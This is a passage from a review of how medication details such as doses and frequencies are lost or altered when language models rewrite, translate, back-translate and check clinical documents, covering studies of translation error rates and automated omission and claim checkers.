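| "Take methotrexate once a day." | 5.2 |

Deleting the warning improves the readability grade, and changing "week" to "day" doesn't affect it. A hospital that judged rewrites by grade alone would therefore prefer the version without the warning and couldn't detect a potentially fatal change in frequency.

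Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, also studied the conflict between readability and accuracy, measuring how readability changes when a prompt demands accuracy. They generated 500 menstrual-health records with software that imitates known links between cycle, sleep and heart rate. GPT-4o and two smaller open models then turned each record into a summary for the patient.

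The models wrote every summary under three prompts. The first only asked for a summary, and the second added rules to keep to the evidence and preserve uncertainty. The third kept those rules and added everyday definitions of medical terms from a dictionary.

| Average for the three models | Simple prompt | With rules | With rules and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims without support in the input | 24.2% | 18.8% | 17.8% |
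| Recorded details missing from the summary | 22.0% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 8.6 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| Medical terms per summary | 19.8 | 28.7 | 35.2 |

The rules reduced unsupported claims by about a fifth and raised the reading level by two school grades. Even with the simple prompt, the text was above the sixth-grade level that some hospital projects aim for. These figures are averages, and the effects varied by model. With rules and definitions, GPT-4o left out fewer details (13.0%, down from 21.9%), while the smallest model left out slightly more.

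Part of the lost readability may be an artefact of the Flesch-Kincaid formula. It counts syllables, so a summary that names a medical term and then explains it gets a worse grade even if the explanation helps the reader. The accuracy figures are also uncertain because software produced them and no clinician checked a sample. The omission measure can count a paraphrased detail as missing.

In one example, a resting heart rate of 65.19 became "65 beats per minute", and 7.97 hours of sleep became "nearly 8 hours". Rounding these numbers makes them easier to read and does no harm. The records contained no doses, but rounding a 2.5 mg dose to "about 3 mg" would be a medication error. A hospital could avoid such errors by copying the dose line unchanged and simplifying only the explanation around it, though Ayadi and colleagues did not test this.

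Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on medicines in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They trained an open model with 12 billion parameters on real US discharge summaries and their patient instructions. Two physicians rated 40 sets of instructions from the better of two versions of the model, judging 16 safe as written, 22 safe after minor changes and two unsafe.

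In one case, the hospital physician had told the patient to stop atenolol because the team had started metoprolol instead. The model's instructions included the new metoprolol but left out stopping atenolol. Both drugs slow the heart, and a patient who still has atenolol at home might take them together. This is a status error at the last step, and a clinician may not read the text again after that.

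Another set of instructions included Valium, which the physician's version did not mention. Alqahtani and colleagues count this as a hallucination, but they compared the model's instructions with the physician's rather than with the summary the model had read, which may have mentioned the drug.

### Real discharge instructions in four languages

Martos and colleagues tested translation on 34 instruction sheets that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued to families in 2023 and 2024. Professional translators and a software system each translated the sheets into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali. Other professional translators scored 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, without knowing who or what had translated them. They classed an error as clinically impactful if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

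The system was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated neural machine translator rather than a large language model (LLM), so the results don't measure how well LLMs translate. The hospital had also tried an LLM on two instruction sheets per language, but its language staff preferred the dedicated translator, and its informatics leaders worried that an LLM might invent content.

| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error, software | Same, professionals | Whole sheets with at least one, software | Same, professionals |
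|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the software did about as well as the professionals on individual sections. Eight of its 34 Spanish sheets contained a clinically impactful error, compared with four of the professionals' sheets. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real doubling. In the other three languages, the software was clearly worse, and its Somali translations were close to unusable.

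Surprisingly, more than half of the professional translators' Chinese sheets had at least one error that the scorers considered clinically impactful. The scorers may have been strict, and people judge harm differently, but human translations evidently can't be treated as an error-free standard.

In the one published example of a medication error, a translation of an asthma plan's "yellow zone" kept "I do not feel good" but omitted the instruction to take rescue and controller medicines to keep from getting worse. The family would know what the zone meant but not what to do. Another translation replaced a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, with a "test tube". Martos and colleagues give no separate error rate for medicines.

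Standard templates supplied all the text in 27 of the 34 sheets. A hospital could have people translate such templates once and reuse the translations. Machine translation would then handle only the personal additions, although these may well include the patient's doses.

### Four language models and eight languages

The most extensive recent test of LLMs had far more favourable results. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 leaflets on vaccines and cancer into eight languages. Two of the languages, Tagalog and Haitian Creole, are "low-resource", meaning little text in them is available for training.

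Each model then translated its own output back into English without access to the original. Software called LaBSE represented the meaning of the original and the back-translation as lists of numbers and scored their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Average scores ranged from 0.921 for Gemini to 0.987 for Claude. Tagalog (0.950) and Haitian Creole (0.955) scored about the same as Spanish (0.954) and Vietnamese (0.953), and the difference between high- and low-resource languages was not statistically significant.

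Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the languages are equal. Two of their other comparisons found a gap. When software compared the models' translations directly with professional ones, the low-resource languages scored 0.837 and the high-resource ones 0.879. The four models' translations also resembled one another slightly less in the low-resource languages.

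A further reason to doubt the measure is that professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 after back-translation, below Claude's average. Claude may have translated better than the professionals, but a simpler explanation is that the score partly reflects how literal a translation is, since a literal translation comes back closer to the original wording than a natural one does.

### Why the two studies do not settle each other

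The Seattle study suggests that machine translation is unsafe outside Spanish, while the later study suggests that it works in all eight languages. The two studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other.

| | Martos and colleagues | Anyaegbuna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | Dedicated translation software | Four LLMs from late 2025 |
| Documents | Discharge instructions from one hospital | Published leaflets |
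| Measure | Translators' judgement of possible harm | Similarity scores from software |
| Languages in both studies | Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese | Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese |
| Low-resource languages | Somali | Tagalog, Haitian Creole |

The newer models may be better, but they were also tested on leaflets that editors had polished, whereas a discharge sheet can contain abbreviations, typing errors and half-sentences. The leaflets and their professional translations are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. To test this, Anyaegbuna and colleagues shuffled the sentences and found no significant change in 83% of model-language combinations. However, shuffling leaves each sentence intact, so a model could still have remembered individual sentences.

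Researchers could resolve the conflict by having current LLMs translate the Seattle sheets and professional translators score the results for harm in the same way. Somali would be the most informative language to test because the older system did worst on it.

### How a tenfold overdose can score 99 out of 100

The measures matter because a score for a whole document can hide a single wrong dose. Anyaegbuna and colleagues also report BLEU, an older score that counts how many words, and runs of two, three and four words, two texts share. Suppose a 200-word sheet includes "prednisolone 5 mg once a day", and the version under test has "50 mg" but is otherwise identical. One changed word breaks one of the 200 single words, two of the 199 pairs, three of the 198 triples and four of the 197 runs of four. For texts of equal length, BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares that still match:

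> (199/200 × 197/199 × 195/198 × 193/197)^(1/4) = 0.987

On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the version with the tenfold overdose scores 98.7. A version that keeps the right dose but replaces ten scattered words with harmless synonyms, such as "medicine" for "medication", scores 87.2, so a hospital that chose the higher-scoring version would choose the one with the overdose.

Scores based on meaning, such as LaBSE, handle synonyms better, but they still reduce a whole document to one number. As a rough model, such a score can be treated as the average of 20 sentence scores. If the wrong dose lowered its sentence to 0.80 and the others stayed at 1, the document would score 0.99, slightly above the best average in the eight-language study. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that these measures may miss invented doses and instructions changed from "take" to "do not take".

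The better version of the instructions that Alqahtani and colleagues tested scored 87% on BERTScore, another measure of similar meaning. They took this as a sign of clinical reliability, but the physicians wanted changes to 24 of the 40 sets they rated. The worse version scored 79%, and the physicians judged 34 of its 40 sets unsafe. Eight points separated mostly unsafe instructions from mostly usable ones, so a hospital can't take a score of 87% to mean that the instructions are 87% correct.

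### Emergency department instructions

Two 2026 studies had people judge LLM translations of emergency department instructions, which is closer to the evidence that the eight-language study lacks. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 randomly chosen free-text instruction sheets that doctors had given to patients. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters rated the translations.

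Average ratings ranged from 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5. One reviewer marked down a single translation for its word for concussion, which turned out to be one of several acceptable Spanish terms. The 100 sheets had no confirmed serious errors, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no human translations for comparison, but the result agrees with the Seattle finding that Spanish is the easiest case.

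Wu and colleagues tested translation into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, which are less often studied. They used the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four sheets of 65 to 109 words written by emergency physicians. A professional translator for each language scored the output without knowing which tool had produced it.

The translators found potentially harmful errors in translations from Copilot and Google Translate, but none in those from ChatGPT-4. However, ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations. Even if 22% of its translations contained such an error, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in 12. The three tools' average scores were also close, at 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5.

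The harmful errors mostly involved abbreviations and explanations of the diagnosis. Abbreviations are common in medication instructions too, so a plain-language step that spells them out before translation might prevent some errors. None of these studies tested the two steps in sequence.

### When translation makes a fact easier to find

A translation can lose information and still help the next model. In *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights*, Tworek, Bargieł and colleagues (2025) used hospital summaries of 1,679 Polish children with allergies. Two small models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma (7 billion), extracted facts from the Polish text and from an English machine translation.

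| Fact | Model | From Polish | From English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex (accuracy) | Llama | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Patient's sex (accuracy) | Gemma | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Names of medicines (score) | Llama | 0.858 | 0.887 |
| Names of medicines (score) | Gemma | 0.609 | 0.740 |

Both effects come from differences between Polish and English grammar. Polish has separate words for a male patient ("pacjent") and a female patient ("pacjentka"), and its verbs and adjectives also reveal the patient's sex. English uses "patient" for both, so the translation removed this information and no later model could recover it. Polish also changes the endings of drug names depending on their role in the sentence, while English keeps one form, which the models recognised more easily.

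A stronger model with good Polish might gain little from the translation. The score also covers only drug names, not doses or frequencies.

Before the extraction, Tworek and colleagues checked 210 of the translations by hand and rated their quality very high. In a sense they were right, because "patient" is a correct translation of "pacjentka", the Polish word for a female patient. But a reviewer who looks for mistakes sentence by sentence can easily overlook the loss of a detail, such as the patient's sex, when each sentence is correct without it.

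Translation also made ages less accurate. The doctors wrote "5 4/12" for five years and four months. For one doctor's summaries, Llama's average error in the child's age rose from about 0.2 years to 3.4 years after translation. A later step that used the age to check a child's dose could reject a correct dose or accept a wrong one.

### Checking a translation by translating it back

A doctor who can't read a translated sheet can also check it by having software translate it back into English (back-translation) and comparing the result with the original.

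If a translated sheet wrongly lists methotrexate as "every day", an accurate back-translation will also read "every day", and the doctor can notice that it doesn't match the original. But an error in the back-translation can make a good translation look wrong, which wastes time, or, more dangerously, make a bad translation look right.

Translating a text back into English can hide translation errors, partly because some words have two meanings. Suppose the instruction is to watch for discharge from a wound, and the software chooses the word for leaving hospital. That word may be translated back as "discharge", so the English looks correct. The model may also correct an error while translating back. If its training data often included "methotrexate once a week", it may write that phrase even when the translation has "every day".

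In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) measured such repairs in manuals for farm machinery. Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in translations into 24 languages, for example by multiplying a number by ten, swapping a unit or removing "not". A small, 1.7-billion-parameter model then translated the faulty text back into English. Oksanen compared the original model with a version trained on the manufacturer's other manuals.

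| Planted error | Still visible with the original model | Still visible after training on the manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% |
| Opposite word, such as "on" for "off" | 70% | 60% |
| Removed "not" | 85% | 66% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% |

The trained model had learned the manuals' usual instructions and restored them. In one case, the Estonian text had been weakened to say that users "should" collect used oil, and the model returned "must". Standard translation-quality scores rose at the same time, so anyone relying on them would have thought the check had improved.

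Changed numbers mostly stayed visible, which is reassuring for doses. A changed frequency may behave more like a changed word, but the study did not test dosing schedules. The study is relevant to hospitals because they also have reasons to train translation software on their own documents. Seattle Children's tried this for three languages and kept the trained version for Vietnamese. That software translated from English, but a back-translator trained the same way might restore the hospital's usual wording and hide where the translation had departed from it.

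Using a different model for the back-translation is an obvious precaution. In the eight-language study, it changed the average similarity score by only 0.001, so the models had not inflated their scores by checking their own work. But the average can't show whether back-translation hid individual errors. Two models that have both learned the usual methotrexate schedule could each correct a mistranslated schedule when translating it back, hiding the error.

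### What physicians notice

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested whether back-translation helps physicians in practice. They recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions with Google's Chinese translations. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient.

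The physicians completed a first round without help. The researchers then randomly assigned them to receive either back-translations or quality estimates, which are software ratings of how well a translation preserves the meaning of the original. Three bilingual physicians had already judged each translation.

| Medication sentence | Risk from the translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimate |
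|---|---|---|---|
| Take doxycycline and Keflex, with doses, for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
| Resume two epilepsy medicines and take clonazepam for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Do not drink or drive while taking the painkiller Norco | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation helped most with the translations that carried at least moderate risk. The quality estimates were less reliable for these, partly because the software had rated two of the nine as consistent with the original. Neither aid helped much with the warning about ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin.

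Across all 28 sentences, however, quality estimates helped more than back-translation. Mehandru and colleagues scored each decision as right or wrong and weighted it by the physician's confidence. Quality estimates raised the score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation left it almost unchanged (7.9 before and 8.6 after). Physicians with quality estimates did better than those with back-translations on good translations but worse on bad ones.

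Some of the high detection rates may therefore reflect general suspicion. A physician who rejected every translation would catch every error but would also withhold every usable translation from patients. The researchers had deliberately picked difficult sentences, and 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate, so a suspicious physician was right more often than they would be with a better translation system. Back-translation still looks worthwhile as an additional check on lines that contain a dose, where a missed error can be serious.

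Back-translation can create false confidence. Mehandru and colleagues describe an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues (2021) in which people wrote messages to book a hotel room in a language they didn't know. Back-translation made them much more confident but did not improve the translations.

### The US requirement for human review

US law requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when accuracy is essential, when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, or when the original contains complex or technical language (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*). Medication instructions clearly meet the first condition. The rule falls under Section 1557, the civil rights provision of the Affordable Care Act, and applies to health programmes that receive funding from the US Department of Health and Human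 Services (HHS, *Section 1557*).

The requirement was still in force on 20 July 2026. IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) reports that a federal court struck down the Section 1557 rule's provisions on gender identity but left the rest standing. HHS also issued a rule in 2026 ending the use of disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to establish discrimination. According to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), that change concerns Title VI, a different civil rights provision. It should not by itself remove the translation requirement.

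The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained the language rules in a December 2024 letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. Anyaegbuna and colleagues quote the letter's guidance that, in urgent circumstances, staff may use a machine translation first if a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable. The patient may have gone home and taken the first doses before that check, so the hospital also needs a way to reach them with a correction.

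Anyaegbuna and colleagues point out that mandatory review could leave speakers of rare languages without any translation, because qualified translators are scarce. They suggest studying whether a system's measured performance could replace review in some cases, but say their data can't justify relaxing the rule. The Seattle results support that caution, since the language with the worst machine translations was also one with little training text.

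The rule covers translation but not any plain-language rewriting before it. A translator who checks the translation only against the English instructions also can't catch a wrong dose that an earlier step introduced into the English.

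## Automated safeguards

Software can protect a medication fact by not rewriting it, by checking the statements in an output, or by looking for facts missing from the output. The evidence below comes mostly from clinical text, but it covers only one step at a time. Researchers tested the checks on hospital summaries and scribe notes, often with planted errors. The main experiment on dividing work used separate tasks rather than a chain.

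### Keeping doses out of the prose

The most direct way to protect a dose is to stop language models from writing it. The pipeline carries a table of medicines alongside the prose. The invented patient's first row would have separate fields for the methotrexate code, the dose and unit, the route, the frequency ("one dose every seven days"), the reason and the status. The model writes the surrounding sentences and leaves a marker where the dose belongs, and ordinary software fills it in from the row. The model can still put the marker in the wrong place, but it can't change a weekly dose to a daily one.

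In the earlier example of a list of 12 medicines with five parts each, four rewriting steps that each damaged one part in 1,000 left 79% of lists fully correct. If a model fills in the table once and software copies it from then on, there are 60 opportunities for error instead of 240, and 94% of lists are fully correct.

The first entry remains the weak point. If speech recognition has turned "fifteen" into "fifty", the software will copy 50 mg into every later document. A copied list can also go out of date, for example when a doctor tells a patient to halve a dose but doesn't update the table. And a table with no field for adverse effects would keep amlodipine's status but lose the ankle swelling. The main drawback is the work of connecting the systems and keeping the list current. Support for this design comes more from reasoning than from trials.

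### Reading the source and labelling model text

When a model must rewrite a fact, it can work from the source instead of the previous summary. At the same error rate, each step adds an average of 0.06 errors to the 60-part list. In a chain without repair, the fourth document contains 0.24 errors on average, and the four documents together contain 0.60. If each document were written directly from the source, the fourth would contain 0.06 and all four together 0.24. A document with an error would also tend to disagree with the others, which a program could detect, whereas in a chain the later documents repeat the earlier mistake.

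Rereading a long record takes time and money, and models miss facts in long inputs. The earlier AgentEHR results suggest giving the model both the full history and a summary. If the clinic has deleted the recording, the model cannot check it and must rely on the signed note, which may already be wrong.

Labels in the record can show which passages a model drafted and which documents that model read. A later program can then treat four copies of "methotrexate once a day" as one piece of evidence and trace them to their origin. Labels are easy to add, but they don't detect errors, and they are hard to maintain once a clinician has edited half the sentences and signed the note. Researchers still need to test whether models reading labelled text give it less weight.

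### Dividing the work

A model may also make fewer mistakes if it has less to do at once. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, tested this at Mount Sinai in New York with batches of 5 to 80 tasks. Each task required a model to find a research abstract, extract fields from a discharge note or calculate a dose. They compared a single agent that received the whole batch and all the tools with a system in which a controlling program sent each task to a separate worker with one tool. Software counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, apart from capitalisation and spacing.

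| | Separate workers | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 5 tasks, four models pooled | 90.6% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy with 80 tasks, four models pooled | 65.3% | 16.6% |
| Accuracy with 80 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini | 91.4% | 33.9% |
| Tokens used for 80 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini | 60,000 | 3.9 million |

Dividing the work saved tokens, the word fragments by which providers usually charge, because no worker had the other 79 tasks in its context. With GPT-4.1-mini, dividing the work took about three times as long as the single agent for five tasks, but just over a third as long for 80.

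Some of the single agent's collapse may reflect failures to return a usable answer, which were common in large batches with the two open models. GPT-4.1-mini is therefore the cleaner comparison, and its gap is just as striking. The models are old, and the curated tasks included no summarising. The workers also ran in parallel, with none depending on another's output, so the experiment supports giving each medicine or field its own short request but provides no evidence for a longer chain.

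Combining the best individual components doesn't guarantee the most accurate pipeline. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested diagnosis on 2,400 real cases of abdominal illness. The system built from the best components reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for one of the top multi-agent systems. A hospital therefore has to test the assembled pipeline as well as each product in it. Agent systems also don't always save tokens. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reports that agents brought modest gains but required more than ten times the tokens and twice the waiting time.

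### Checking each claim against the record

A claim checker splits the output into short statements and tests each one. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also splits the patient's record into short statements. For each statement in the output, it searches the record for the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version. An LLM judge then decides whether those facts support the statement, fail to support it or don't address it.

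To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from the hospital-course summaries of 100 intensive-care patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority decided the final label. VeriFact's best agreement with the final labels was 92.7% in this first version. *One note in three* reports that the later journal version reached 93.2%.

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, because two clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. That comparison puts the clinicians at a disadvantage. When two people disagree, only one of them may be wrong. If each clinician independently picks the right one of two labels with probability p, they agree with probability

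> p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 88.5% then implies that each clinician is right about 94% of the time. The table applies this rough estimate to the model-written summaries in the first version.

| Unit checked | Agreement between clinicians | One clinician's estimated accuracy | VeriFact's agreement with final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |

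VeriFact looks about as good as one clinician at checking sentences and somewhat worse at checking single claims. This is still impressive for a method that needs no staff time.

Agreement is also a poor guide to how many errors a checker catches. In the published example summary, 27 of 30 statements were supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 90% while catching no errors. The final labels are least reliable for claims that may be unsupported, which are the most important to label correctly. For single claims from model-written summaries that at least one clinician marked as unsupported, agreement between clinicians was only 34%.

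Splitting a summary into separate claims can create errors. One summary listed several tests and several illnesses they had ruled out, and the model turned this into the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eye, which that test cannot examine. Splitting can also hide errors. Suppose the record says the team stopped amlodipine because of ankle swelling, but the summary says only "Amlodipine. Ankle swelling." The model might split this into the claims that the patient took amlodipine and had swollen ankles. The record supports both claims, so checking them would not reveal the omission.

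VeriFact treats everything in the record as true. Chung and colleagues warn that it can retrieve a mistake from an old note even after a clinician has corrected it in a newer one. In a pipeline, a scribe's erroneous "methotrexate once a day" would become evidence for the same error in the next document. Labeling model-written text could help by letting the checker look for support elsewhere first.

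Safeguards built into agents also miss some errors. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, they filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations, yet hallucinations remained prevalent. This type of checker cannot find omissions, because a missing fact produces no claim to test.

### Finding what is missing

To find an omission, a checker must work out what the source contains, decide which facts matter and establish that the output lacks them. LLM judges are bad at this when asked directly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to the scribe census. They repaired clinical notes until each contained the important facts from its transcript, then made 293 copies with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered.

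Of eight judge designs, the one that best detected omissions scored the faulty copy below the complete note in 63% of pairs where the fault was an omission, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The same design reached 94% when the fault was an added or altered fact. In practice, a judge has no complete copy to compare with. Judges that were asked a yes-or-no question about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes.

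Fox and colleagues attribute this to the model having no specific text to examine when it is asked an open question such as "is anything missing?", whereas a wrong dose appears in the note. Better wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation barely helped. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each was in the note.

They tested two versions. In one, a model that never sees the note extracts about 39 facts, another grades their importance, and a third marks each as present or absent. In the other, one model gets a single prompt to do all this in its reasoning.

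| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the clinician receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

Even the better result leaves almost two-thirds of the faulty notes undetected. Detection also depends heavily on how the software combines its findings. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and faulty ones 92.9%, so a threshold on the average hardly separated them. On a held-out part of the test set, flagging a note if any critical fact was absent caught 20.6% of faulty notes, while a threshold using the same evidence and with the same false-alarm rate caught 7.6%.

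Both versions of the checker miss nearly all omissions when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note. For example, if a penicillin rash is in the narrative but missing from the allergy field, the checker finds it in the narrative and marks it as present. The version with separate steps caught none of 57 such omissions, and the single prompt caught four. Checking each section of the note separately might help, since the other mention was nearly always under a different heading.

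A hospital can reduce the guesswork by having clinicians write the list of facts. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) reports that a jury of models, given key facts chosen by clinicians, agreed with a seven-physician panel at a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 81%, compared with 67% for a single expert. Because someone has to prepare a list for every patient, this method suits product testing better than daily note checking.

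### Learning importance from old summaries

Deciding which facts matter takes the most resources when a hospital stay is long. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make that decision, using data from 5,000 hospital stays. An LLM marked which sentences in the notes the clinician had used in their summary, and the small model learned to predict this. For a new stay, the small model selects the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to use. An LLM then checks whether the draft summary covers them, and the system presents any it doesn't cover as possible omissions.

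Each check costs $0.03 to $0.13 and takes under 20 seconds. In a test on 25 stays, two clinicians each reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates per summary, without knowing which system had produced them.

| | OmitEHR | LLM scores every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Candidates confirmed by both | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Confirmed by at least one, per summary | 5.64 | 3.32 |

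OmitEHR clearly used the reviewers' time better. But the clinicians agreed on only half of the omissions that either had confirmed, and the test included no harmless sentences to check how often they would confirm those too. It also didn't measure how many omissions the system missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per stay.

OmitEHR's coverage rule has a serious gap for medicines. It reports only source sentences that have no coverage, and it counts a sentence as indirectly covered if the sentence supports something in the summary but adds a value or timing. If the source contains "methotrexate 10 mg once a week" and the summary only "methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis", OmitEHR would probably not report the missing frequency. Learning from past summaries can also preserve bad habits. If clinicians rarely wrote down why they stopped a drug, the model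 learns to treat the reason as unimportant.

### A guarantee about missed errors

None of these methods lets a hospital predict how many errors will go undetected. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses examples with known errors to decide how cautious a checker must be. An LLM judge scores how well the source supports each summary sentence, how important each source sentence is, and whether the summary covers it. CARE then chooses the score thresholds at which it highlights a sentence for the clinician.

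For unsupported statements, let R be the share of n example documents in which at least one such statement goes unflagged, and let α be the highest acceptable risk. CARE picks the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

> n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With α at 15%, the checker may fail on at most 51 of 350 examples. The added 1/(n + 1) is a safety margin for the next, unseen document, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows.

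CARE needs two thresholds for omissions, one for importance and one for coverage, and must set them together. When Bedi and colleagues used this kind of method to set only the importance threshold and then chose the coverage threshold arbitrarily, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on document type. The full method tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first pair it can't certify.

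The resulting guarantee applies only to averages across documents. For unsupported statements, it limits the average chance that a document contains an unflagged one. For omissions, it limits the average share that CARE fails to highlight, with 95% confidence. Documents without omissions count as zero, so if half the documents have none, an average of 15% allows CARE to miss 30% of the omissions in the other half. The method also gives every omission in a document the same weight, so a missed methotrexate frequency counts the same as a missed follow-up visit.

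The guarantee depends on the examples being representative of the documents CARE will check in use. A new scribe, note template or specialty can make them unrepresentative, and the hospital would then have to recalibrate. GPT-5 labelled the errors in the examples, so the guarantee applies to errors as labelled by GPT-5. Measured against one clinician's labels, CARE missed 21% of omissions in a small set of consultation notes, above the 15% target.

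On average, CARE met its targets on all five types of document tested, four of them clinical, but it had to highlight a lot of text to do so. For omissions, it marked 26% to 72% of the source sentences. That is about two sentences for a radiology report but 236 for a discharge summary written from a long record, and a busy doctor is unlikely to read all 236.

Three clinicians tested CARE in 75 reviews. Without it, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With it, 79.0% were either highlighted by the software or found by the clinician, and reviews took no longer. The 79.0% includes highlighted omissions whether or not a clinician acted on them. The clinicians themselves marked 60.3% with CARE, an increase that could be due to chance, and an automated comparison found similar reductions in omissions after editing with and without CARE.

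### When weekly becomes daily

In this invented example, the source note lists methotrexate 10 mg by mouth once a week for rheumatoid arthritis, but the discharge summary changes this to once a day. The table shows what each check should do, based on reasoning rather than experiment. The last column covers a harder case, in which a scribe's note already contained "once a day" and the summary repeats it accurately.

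| Check | This step made the error | The note was already wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Range rule for a single dose | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rule for dose, frequency and reason | Catches it if the reason is in the text | The same |
| Comparison with a list from the prescription | Catches it | Catches it |
| Comparison with a list from the scribe's note | Catches it | Misses it |
| Claim checker that searches the record | Should catch it | Catches it only if it finds a conflicting entry |
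| Second model that reads only the summary | May catch it if the reason is in the text | The same |

A simple range rule misses the error because 10 mg is a normal single dose. A better rule would check that patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate weekly, but it needs the reason for treatment. Without the reason, the rule must either accept daily methotrexate for everyone or raise an alarm for every cancer patient who takes it daily. The second model reads only the summary, so the summary must include the reason too.

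Comparing the summary with the prescription is the most reliable check here, and it doesn't need a language model if both record the frequency in a separate field. Software can then compare "every seven days" with "every day" and report a mismatch. If the summary gives the frequency only in a sentence, a model has to extract it first, which can introduce another error.

The claim checker's result depends on which documents it retrieves. Suppose a rheumatologist's letter lists a weekly dose and the scribe's note lists a daily one. If the search finds both, the LLM judge receives conflicting evidence, but if it finds only the scribe's note, the judge will mark the dangerous daily dose as supported. If the summary leaves out the frequency, the claim checker has no frequency claim to test. A fact list made from the source could catch the omission, provided the frequency is its own entry.

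### False alarms and shared mistakes

A check that catches more errors usually interrupts clinicians more often. A check that compares medication lists raises an alarm whenever a doctor deliberately changes a dose, until someone updates the source list. A claim checker flags new information even when it is true. In VeriFact's test, agreement on single claims was only about 79% for summaries written by people, even when the only labels were "supported" and "not supported". Those summaries contained facts from outside the available notes, as a draft would after a clinician corrected it.

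The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are. In the scribe census, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission, so the table applies Fox and colleagues' rates to 1,000 notes, 154 of them with an omission. The last three rows use rates they measured on 261 notes from the census.

| Check and test notes | Omissions caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
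| Separate steps, planted omissions | 38 | 23 | 62% |
| Single prompt, planted omissions | 57 | 52 | 52% |
| Separate steps, scribe notes | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Single prompt, scribe notes | 131 | 374 | 26% |
| Single prompt, scribe notes, new threshold | 50 | 44 | 53% |

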